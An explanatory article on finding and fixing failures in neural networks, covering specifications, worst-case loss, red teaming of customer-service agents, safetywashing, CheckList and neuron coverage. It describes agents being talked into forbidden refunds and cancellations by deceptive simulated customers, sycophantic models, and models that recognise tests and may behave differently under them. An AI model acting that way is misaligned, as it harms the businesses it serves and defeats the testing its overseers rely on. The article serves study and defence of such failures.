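# Finding and eliminating bad behaviour in neural networks: the methods and the goals they serve

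## Failures, specifications and the search for them

Neural networks sort photographs, steer robots, answer customers and write software, and they sometimes do things their makers did not want. For example, a photo classifier might mistake a sloth for a car, or a chatbot might explain how to commit fraud. Several research communities try to find such failures before they do damage, and then to remove them. Their goals range from computer security to preventing catastrophe, but their methods overlap a good deal.

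A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last one produces the answer. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It feeds the network many examples, measures how wrong each answer is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep some examples out of training as a test set, and use the network's score on them to estimate how well it will do on new examples of the same kind.

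A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. It produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the text that a user or a program gives it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit the model to a job or a way of behaving. Developers can also use software to turn a model into an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as pursuing a goal with the help of tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. Tools can make a model's mistakes more serious, because an agent can send a refund when a chatbot could only write that one was coming.

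### What counts as a failure

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug, from a programmer's point of view, as any behaviour inconsistent with the system's specification, meaning what its makers intended it to do. Likewise, a failure is any behaviour of the network that breaks its specification, whatever the cause. A fraudster may provoke it, an honest customer may trigger it with an odd request, or it may happen by chance. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) defines a bug slightly differently, as the imperfection that causes a gap between actual and required conditions. Distinguishing the imperfection from the behaviour is useful because one imperfection can produce thousands of failures.

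Some specifications fit in a formula. The best-known one demands that a small change to an image must not change its label:

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label, and $f(x')$ is the label that the network $f$ gives to an altered image $x'$. $D$ measures the distance between two images, commonly as the largest change to any single pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that the specification allows. Kohli and colleagues illustrated a breach with a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which a classifier labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 per pixel, the same classifier labelled it "race car", again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest change is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The altered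 sloth is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a network fail.

The formula is precise, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the small-change setting is highly limited and does not perfectly match real threats. They still defend it as a useful exercise, because a network that fails even here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

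The rule "Do not help with a crime" has no such formula. Somebody has to read the output and decide whether it breaks the rule, which can be hard even for an expert. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of laboratory protocols that serve harmless and harmful biology equally well. It adds that a user can split some harmful tasks into steps that are each innocent, so no single answer breaks the rule. Leading developers now publish long documents, under names such as "model specification" or "constitution", that try to make these distinctions in ordinary language.

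Many working specifications mix rules that a program can check with rules that it can't. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) contains sample instructions for an online shop's customer-service model. The model must keep every message to three sentences or fewer and be "agreeable, empathetic, and clear". A few lines of code can check the length but not the tone. The ban on creating discounts can be checked only in part, because a program can inspect the discounts that the model enters in the till but will struggle to detect a vague promise of one in the chat.

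A network can also meet its specification and still do harm if the specification is wrong. Engineers use the term validation for checking that the specification is right. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions, and a search for answers that users dislike will not find this behaviour.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The usual way to score a network is to average over a test set. In symbols, the average loss is

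$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[\,L(f(x),y)\,\big]$$

$L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer $f(x)$ gets further from the right answer $y$. $\mathcal{X}$ stands for the source of the examples, for instance all the photographs that customers of some app might send, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from that source. Carlini and colleagues give one common form of the worst-case loss, which differs by a single operation:

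$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each example, $\max$ picks out the permitted alteration $x'$ on which the network does worst, and only that loss enters the average.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two can be. A network labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and its loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. There are four photographs, and the specification permits exactly 1,000 slightly altered copies of each.

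| Photograph | Loss on the original | Wrong answers among the 1,000 copies | Loss on the worst copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The network makes no errors on the originals. On randomly chosen copies it makes 3 errors in 4,000, a loss of 0.00075, which most test reports would round to zero. Its worst-case loss, however, is 0.75. Someone who wants a poisonous mushroom to pass as edible needs the network to misclassify only one of the mushroom's 1,000 copies.

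The formula from Carlini and colleagues still averages over photographs. A stricter version takes the maximum over a stated set of inputs $S$, $\max_{x \in S} L(f(x), y)$, where $y$ is the right answer for each input $x$. In the mushroom case, this maximum equals 1. The stricter version is easier to apply to language models, where $S$ might be every conversation of up to twenty messages and $L$ a score for how harmful the reply is.

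Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on how much harm one mistake can do. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where worst-case performance must be acceptable. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that came out of research at OpenAI, raises the same concern about advanced AI systems, that a model may perform well on everything like its training data and still behave unacceptably on some input once in use.

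The worst case is much harder to measure than the average. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of an average, but they will usually miss a rare failure, and computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for most networks. Finding a bad input proves that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on that input, but a failed search proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. Only a mathematical proof, which is what "verification" will mean here, can establish an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

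### The six working parts

Nearly every method in this field combines a specification, a space to search, a searcher, a judge, a repair and a re-test. We can illustrate each part's role with an invented online lamp shop, whose language model answers customers and has a tool that issues refunds.

The shop's specification includes the rule that the model may pay a refund only after the warehouse has logged the returned lamp. This rule is about as clear as plain English allows, but a model may still break it. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave retail agents the simple instruction to authenticate customers before any sensitive action. Their attacks still got past it in 6.7% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-4o and in up to 46.7% against a Qwen model. Both models are now well behind the frontier.

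Testers have to search everything a customer could type in a conversation of up to twenty messages. If customers can also upload photographs and the testers leave these out, they will miss failures that start with a forged receipt. Testers narrow the search further with a threat model, a set of assumptions about the goals, knowledge and abilities of whoever causes the failure. The lamp shop assumes a customer who wants money, has read the public returns policy and cannot alter the warehouse log. Carlini and colleagues insist that even people with no interest in security need a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

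The shop uses a second language model as the searcher, which plays the customer. In 200 conversations it politely asks for refunds on lamps it has not sent back, and the shop's model refuses every time. The testers then tell the searcher to lie, so it invents a tracking number, claims that the warehouse system is running a day behind, and mentions a sick child. The shop's model grants the refund in 14 of the next 200 conversations. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a failure, has risen from 0% to 7% with no change to the model under test.

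Real measurements also depend on the searcher. Nakash and colleagues tested an airline's customer-service agent, running on GPT-4o, with two kinds of simulated customer. One asked directly for forbidden things, such as the cancellation of a ticket that did not allow it, and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. The other, a system of several models, first studied the airline's policy, planned a false story, and listed the true facts to withhold. It succeeded in 70%. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two versions of a single case with the same customer, order and product. In one version the customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on file, and in the other the customer uses a series of tricks to try to have the value sent to an outside email address.

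The lamp shop's judge is a short program that compares each payment with the warehouse log and records a failure if there is no entry. Other rules would need a person or another language model as judge, and either can be wrong. Even when the judge is a program, somebody has to decide what to count. Nakash and colleagues started from a benchmark that marked an agent down whenever it failed to complete a task correctly. This was too broad for their purpose, because an agent that botches a fraudulent cancellation has failed at the task but given the fraudster nothing. They therefore ran a second agent told to ignore the policy, compared its actions with the approved ones, and inspected each difference by hand. They found that 20 of the 50 airline tasks involved a real breach, and on these they counted only the forbidden action as a success for the attacker.

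To repair the model, the shop could fine-tune it on the 14 bad conversations, with a correct reply in place of the payment in each. Training a network on failures found by searching for them in that network is called adversarial training. But the 14 conversations may hold less information than they seem to, because they might all be the tracking-number story in different words. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* notes that many similar bugs tend to lie near any one bug, so each further find of the same sort is worth less. The shop could instead change the refund tool to reject any payment without a log entry. If the log is correct, that would stop this failure whatever the customer types, but the model could still promise money that never arrives.

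Suppose the shop chooses fine-tuning. In the re-test, the repaired model refuses a refund in all 14 of the old conversations, but this is weak evidence because it has just trained on them. New lies from the same searcher get a refund in one of 200 conversations. The testers also try a held-out attack, a kind of search that was not used in the repair, in which the customer claims to be the shop's regional manager. This works 9 times in 200. The model also now refuses refunds to 6 of 100 honest customers who did return their lamps. If the shop had re-run only the original 14 conversations, it would have concluded that the problem was solved.

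### DeepMind's programme of 2019

Much of this scheme was in place before language models became widespread products. An early statement of it is a post by Kohli and colleagues, which the AI company DeepMind published in March 2019. The post contrasted the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another with the need for acceptable behaviour in the worst case, and proposed work on adversarial testing, robust training and formal verification. Interest in proof was older. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, had already said, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

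Adversarial testing deliberately searched for the worst outcome. Researchers had learned from work on image classifiers to distrust weak searches, because many models that looked robust under a weak attack fell to essentially 0% accuracy under a stronger one. The DeepMind group applied adversarial testing to agents that learn from rewards. One of its methods directly adjusted the agent's situation to minimise the expected reward. Another trained a separate network on past experience to predict which situations would make the agent fail, and concentrated the tests on those situations. The tests found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed altogether.

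Agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze matched human players on average, but the search found mazes in which they failed almost every time. The agents still struggled in those mazes after the researchers removed many of the walls, leaving layouts that looked surprisingly simple. No attacker was involved, and Kohli and colleagues concluded that systems need protection against natural failures as well as hostile ones.

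Testing tends to make a network look more reliable than it is, because the search may miss the worst input. Robust training addresses this weakness. Using a technique called interval bound propagation, researchers calculated limits on everything the network could output for a whole set of inputs at once, and trained the network to keep those limits within the specification. This lowered the provable error rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images.

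Formal verification used tighter bounds of the same general kind to prove that no violation exists. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* describes the underlying method, which calculates an upper bound on the largest possible violation of a specification. The bound is valid even if the calculation is stopped early, but if it is too loose, the method can fail to prove a property that is true.

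Kohli and colleagues said they still needed specifications closer to real-world concerns than small changes to images, and systems that could learn a specification from human feedback when nobody could write it down precisely. They also hoped that AI would help to run the searches. Language models have since done part of that work, both searching for failures and judging the results.

The 2019 post does not cover several methods that are now common. It leaves out jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the large red-teaming exercises in which people and models try to find them. It also leaves out searching a network's internal workings for signs of trouble, removing dangerous material from the training data, making a finished model lose a dangerous skill, and monitoring a model's written reasoning while it works. The Singapore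 International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety discusses all of these in its 2026 survey and judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. It adds that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour under test harder to trust. The DeepMind group did not raise this difficulty with its maze agents.

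## Who looks for failures and why

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing a network against an adversary: to stop a real attacker, to learn how badly a system can behave in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning still is from human abilities. The lamp shop looks for failures for the first reason, because customers might rob it. The DeepMind group was interested in the worst case when it looked for mazes that defeated its agents, since nobody was attacking them.

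### Three reasons for searching

Anyone who gains from a network's mistakes is a potential attacker. Carlini and colleagues mention malware writers who want a scanner to pass a malicious file, and advertisers who want an ad blocker to mistake an advertisement for ordinary content. They also repeat the popular example of an altered road sign that fools a self-driving car, but add that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm such cars.

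Worst-case testing is useful even where no attacker exists, because random testing is so bad at finding rare failures. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails once in a billion situations, a million tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of finding a failure. The testers would almost certainly see no failures, so they could not tell this system from one that never fails. A search that aims for failures has a better chance of finding one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not make it fail either.

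Networks have matched or beaten people at Go, chess and some kinds of image classification. Yet an adversary can often alter the images so that a network with superhuman accuracy does no better than random guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and networks make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. They also note that people fall for some adversarial examples when they have only a moment to look at an image, which makes the contrast a little less sharp.

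The reason for testing should shape the test. Testers protecting a spam filter from spammers who cannot see its model might let the searcher send messages and observe which ones get through, and count only spam that passes as honest mail. Testers who want to know the worst-case behaviour of a car's vision system should give the searcher full access to the network and count every dangerous error. A scientist comparing networks with people needs altered images that people still label correctly, because otherwise the comparison means little.

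Some rules apply whatever the reason for testing. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, and to keep secret only things that are easy to replace, as cryptographers do with keys. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Existing attacks were tuned against older defences, so a new defence may stop them without being any safer.

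### The groups and their standards

The table below roughly describes seven groups that search for failures. Many people belong to several groups. Ian Goodfellow, for example, co-wrote the guidance by Carlini and colleagues while working at Google Brain, part of a company with many products to protect.

| Group | What counts as a failure | Usual cause | Tolerable failure rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
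| Security researchers | An attacker achieves a goal that the defence should block | An attacker | Ideally none within the threat model | Adaptive attacks fail or cost more than they earn |
| Machine-learning scientists | An error that reveals a gap in what the network learned | The training method or data | No fixed limit | An explanation, or an improvement that carries over to new tests |
| Aircraft and vehicle engineers | A dangerous action or a missed hazard | Chance and unusual conditions | Extremely low per hour or per mile | A proof or a credible estimate below the limit |
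| Researchers on bias and toxic language | Unfair treatment or abusive text | Patterns in the training data, sometimes a provoking user | No agreed limit | Similar treatment across groups and less abuse |
| Companies | A product breaks its rules or helps with misuse | Honest and dishonest users | Depends on the cost of each failure | Misuse is rare and difficult, and honest users still get help |
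| Alignment researchers | A harmful act that the model could have avoided | The model's own aims | Close to zero for catastrophic acts | Good behaviour even where bad behaviour would go unnoticed |
| Governments and auditors | Large-scale harm or a broken legal duty | Any of the above | Thresholds, many still undecided | Evidence that outsiders can check |

In principle, security researchers apply the strictest standard. A defence works only if no attack within the threat model gets past it, because one repeatable failure may be all an attacker needs. In practice, people often accept weaker defences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. Such a detector may still catch known malware from unsophisticated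 attackers, or help experts decide which files to examine first.

A machine-learning scientist may welcome a failure that explains something. Gilmer and colleagues note that much early research on adversarial examples had no security motive. It began with the surprising discovery that tiny changes to an image could cause large mistakes, and many later papers did not evaluate a defence.

Aircraft and vehicle engineers need to protect people from accidents, whether or not anyone causes them on purpose. Aviation regulators conventionally want catastrophic system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would learn almost nothing about failures this rare from a million random trials, so for small networks, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, researchers have looked for mathematical proofs.

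The vehicle also has to stay safe when the network makes mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues observe that stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Even a perfect sign classifier would not help where a sign is missing. Carmakers therefore need a control system that tolerates classifier errors, and the failure rate that matters is that of the whole car rather than the classifier alone.

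A single reply can be abusive, but unfairness often shows up only when researchers compare many replies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes Discrim-Eval, a benchmark (a standard test) in which a language model decides on loans, scholarships and organ transplants. Researchers then compare the decisions by age, gender and race. Turning down one loan application may be correct, but turning down the same application more often when the applicant is a woman is a failure, even if nobody can tell which decision was wrong. Such tests cover only the prejudices their designers thought to include. For example, another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, concentrates on stereotypes common in the United States.

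Companies have to weigh failures against each other. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting spam through, and that designers of spam filters already allow for this. A company can also change the product around the network. A voice assistant could announce every command it receives, so that its owner would notice a command hidden in a television advertisement. A social media site can ban somebody after the first forbidden upload, so an attacker doesn't get the thousands of attempts that many published attacks rely on.

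When the goal is to prevent misuse, a language model can fail by answering correctly, for example by giving accurate instructions for making a weapon, and a more knowledgeable model can fail more badly. Companies cannot expect to stop every attempt. In one 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use. Still, safeguards have made attacks on leading models require much more work, which a company may consider a success.

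Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and many worry about a single catastrophic act by a very capable system. Their distinctive concern is that training may give a model aims its developers did not want. A low failure rate per conversation gives little assurance against such an act, because a popular model takes part in an enormous number of conversations. Ziegler and colleagues practised avoiding such failures on a harmless substitute task, in which a classifier had to catch every description of an injury in a story.

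### Governments and the European testing duty

Governments care about most of these failures at once. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, representing 13 countries, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their concerns included cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual images made without consent, harm to vulnerable users' mental health, and AI systems escaping human control. They described red teaming as a pillar of risk management, though it shows only the failures that somebody manages to find. They hoped future methods would give numerical assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

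Auditors need close access to a model, but its developer wants to protect trade secrets and may also want to know the tests in advance. A company testing its own model does not face this conflict. The Singapore participants suggested a facility in which the auditor cannot read the model's weights and the developer cannot see which tests the auditor runs. They considered such facilities technically possible but found that few auditors can use one yet. They also thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them.

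The Singapore priorities are not legally binding, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act has been since 2 August 2025. It requires some developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act's own definition covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

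Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that can serve as the foundation for many AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers whose models carry systemic risk have additional duties, such as notifying the Commission and reporting incidents. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

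The lamp shop would not fall under Article 55 merely because its chatbot runs on such a model. Fine-tuning the model would probably not change this, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. The model's original developer would have to do the adversarial testing, and may not have considered refunds for lamps. The clause on testing sets no maximum attack success rate, so regulators will have to judge whether a provider has tested and mitigated enough.

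### Small changes and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most papers claiming to improve the security of image classifiers had studied a game with no clear connection to security. They surveyed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the network then mislabels it.

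Real attackers rarely face those limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or add a wide border to get past a copyright detector. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the rest of the message from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make a change nobody could notice, but found no compelling example. An attacker can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

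They also tested the best available defence against small changes for MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, under looser rules. When they altered only the background pixels, so that a person could still read each digit, the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. A second attack, which had no access to the network's weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

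In an even simpler attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Many of the defences in the survey lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which made the defended networks more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

Goodfellow, a co-author of this paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He suggested that the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He wanted designers to estimate how often attackers would appear and choose a defence accordingly. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies only to attackers who follow the small-change rules, so it does not address the objection that real attackers may not follow them.

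Carlini and colleagues defend the small-change game as a minimum hurdle, which is compatible with most of what Gilmer and colleagues found. Resistance to small changes may be necessary for security but far from sufficient, and the MNIST experiment shows how large the gap can be. Neither paper rules out studying small changes for reasons other than security. The game is practical for research because a barely changed image should keep its old label, so a program can judge the answer without asking a person.

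The critique applies most strongly to papers that claim to protect a real system, and much less to those that study worst-case behaviour or how networks learn. Attacks on language models also fit the broader rules that Gilmer and colleagues wanted, because a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually type anything and has no reason to keep the prompt close to a harmless one.

### Robustness and general capability

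Ren and colleagues also questioned what robustness research achieves, since a larger network with more training may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable overall. They call it "safetywashing" to present such general improvements as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

To measure the problem, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, $PC_1$. Each model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

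$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is 100% for identical rankings, about zero for unrelated ones and −100% for opposite ones. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

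The robustness tests differ sharply. Some use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter the network's error. For the image tests, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the capabilities score.

| Test | What the network faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language-reasoning questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
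| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distracting text | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes to individual words | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of text that a gradient-guided search adds to a prompt | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
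| PGD | Small pixel changes that a gradient-guided search finds | −41.8% |

A rising score on ImageNet-A shows little more than that image classifiers have improved. AdvGLUE has a similar problem. The ordinary questions it is based on already had a 61.7% correlation with model capability, so adding typos and distractions barely changed what the test measured. However, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

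The jailbreak prompts came from a fixed collection, so the figures do not show how each model would fare against an adaptive attack. A weak model may also look safe because it cannot carry out a harmful request even when it does not refuse. The strongest models in the published sample of scores were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, which current systems have long overtaken. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change, and suspect that ANLI and ImageNet-A measured something more distinctive when they were new.

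A test that tracks capability can arguably still be useful if researchers compare methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match events. Across language models, the score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but on a single model it can help to compare ways of improving those probabilities. They doubt that researchers will keep to comparisons on the same model. Early work on corrupted images used scores that controlled for general ability, but later papers moved away from them.

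The reason a network improved matters more to some people than to others. A carmaker whose vision system misses fewer pedestrians has no reason to mind if the improvement came from a larger network. But a funder of safety research should mind a great deal, because the money may have gone to an improvement that larger networks would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues would rather direct that money to problems that persist or get worse as models grow.

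Bias researchers can also end up measuring capability. Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs had low correlations with capability, but a version of the BBQ bias test in which the text supplies the answer had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's designers meant that version to check ordinary question answering, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

### Failures that a capable model could avoid

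Alignment researchers often separate failures of competence from failures the model was capable of avoiding. Suppose the lamp shop's model pays a refund because it misreads a date in the warehouse log. Now suppose it reads the log correctly and understands the rule, but pays the same refund because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers. Reading more accurately would have prevented the first refund but not the second.

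One version of this idea is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. Another concerns honesty. A model may state a falsehood because it has the facts wrong, or even though it represents the truth internally. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish these cases because it marks both answers wrong.

Scientists still do not know whether today's models have coherent goals, so in practice much alignment research studies behaviour. Critics ask whether this makes it any different from ordinary robustness research, since robustness researchers were already looking for inputs on which a model behaves badly. Ren and colleagues call many of the proposed boundaries between alignment and capability "distinctions without a difference". They found that MT-Bench, a common test of how well chat models satisfy human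 preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability.

Some of their own results support the alignment researchers, though. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. The correlation was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, or repeating a user's preferred answer, so more capable models were more sycophantic. It was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models seek power or cause harm in text adventure games. On these tests, more capable models were better at recognising what was right but did not behave better. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may differ from tests of behaviour in this way, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

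A wrong specification that rewards users' approval can produce sycophancy without any hidden aim. The case for a separate field is stronger where a model might behave differently in tests than in real use. An altered photograph that fools a classifier in the laboratory should also fool it on a phone, because the classifier cannot detect where it is running. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test, and concluded that its own results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

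The distinction therefore affects the repair and the retest more than the search. If the lamp shop's model misreads dates, the shop can train it on more warehouse logs and test it on new ones. If the model gives refunds to please customers, the shop also needs to change what training rewards. It should then test the model in conversations that look like ordinary business, with no hint that anyone will check the refunds.

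## Test suites and human red teams

People can look for failures by writing a set of tests in advance and running it on any model, or by talking to a live model and changing their approach when an attempt fails. A written test suite is easy to rerun after every repair, while a live tester can follow up a suspicious answer. Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right thing to try.

### CheckList

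Programmers routinely write small tests for each thing a program should be able to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this practice to language models with a method called CheckList, which needs no access to a model's weights. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are three kinds of test.

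A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known answer. For example, a sentiment model, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should not label "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes a detail that should not affect the output. If a customer tweets that an airline should be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

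Invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to label the original text, so testers can run them on thousands of real tweets. For the simple examples, CheckList provides templates with gaps for a verb or noun and software that suggests words to fill them.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. These are some of the failure rates:

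| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" and similar sentences | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar sentences | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Current language models would handle most of these sentences easily, but the results still show that a high accuracy score can hide simple failures. Two research models got more than 91% of the negated sentences in a standard benchmark right, yet failed many of CheckList's simpler ones. The benchmark sentences came from film reviews and presumably contained other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

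Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours with the method. The team already had special tests for negation and years of customer complaints, but still found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the numbers are rough, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

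All three commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Low coverage is a warning because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never ran. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, since almost every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of their systems, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the network's units, or neurons.

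They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

The tester chooses the threshold $t$. DeepXplore, a testing program, alters an ordinary input to activate neurons that earlier tests missed and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. Disagreement signals a likely error without a human judge. If one network steers a car left and the others steer it right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

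DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guardrail. The errors were real, but they do not show that neuron coverage helped find them, because DeepXplore was also searching for disagreement between networks.

Later studies examined coverage more directly, and most of the results were discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one standard measure of robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted the faults that different test sets exposed and rarely found a significant correlation with coverage. One measure it examined, which rewards tests that activate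 a network in unusual ways, correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided searches expose fewer defects than gradient-guided ones. However, retraining a network on the failures from the gradient-guided search did not repair the failures from the coverage-guided search. Coverage-guided searches may therefore find some defects that gradient-guided ones miss.

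Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. A newer criterion called NLC does away with the threshold and rewards tests that spread the neurons' outputs widely. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance, on which NLC relies, is 100. Now add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5:

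$$\frac{10^2+(-10)^2+5^2+(-5)^2}{4}=62.5$$

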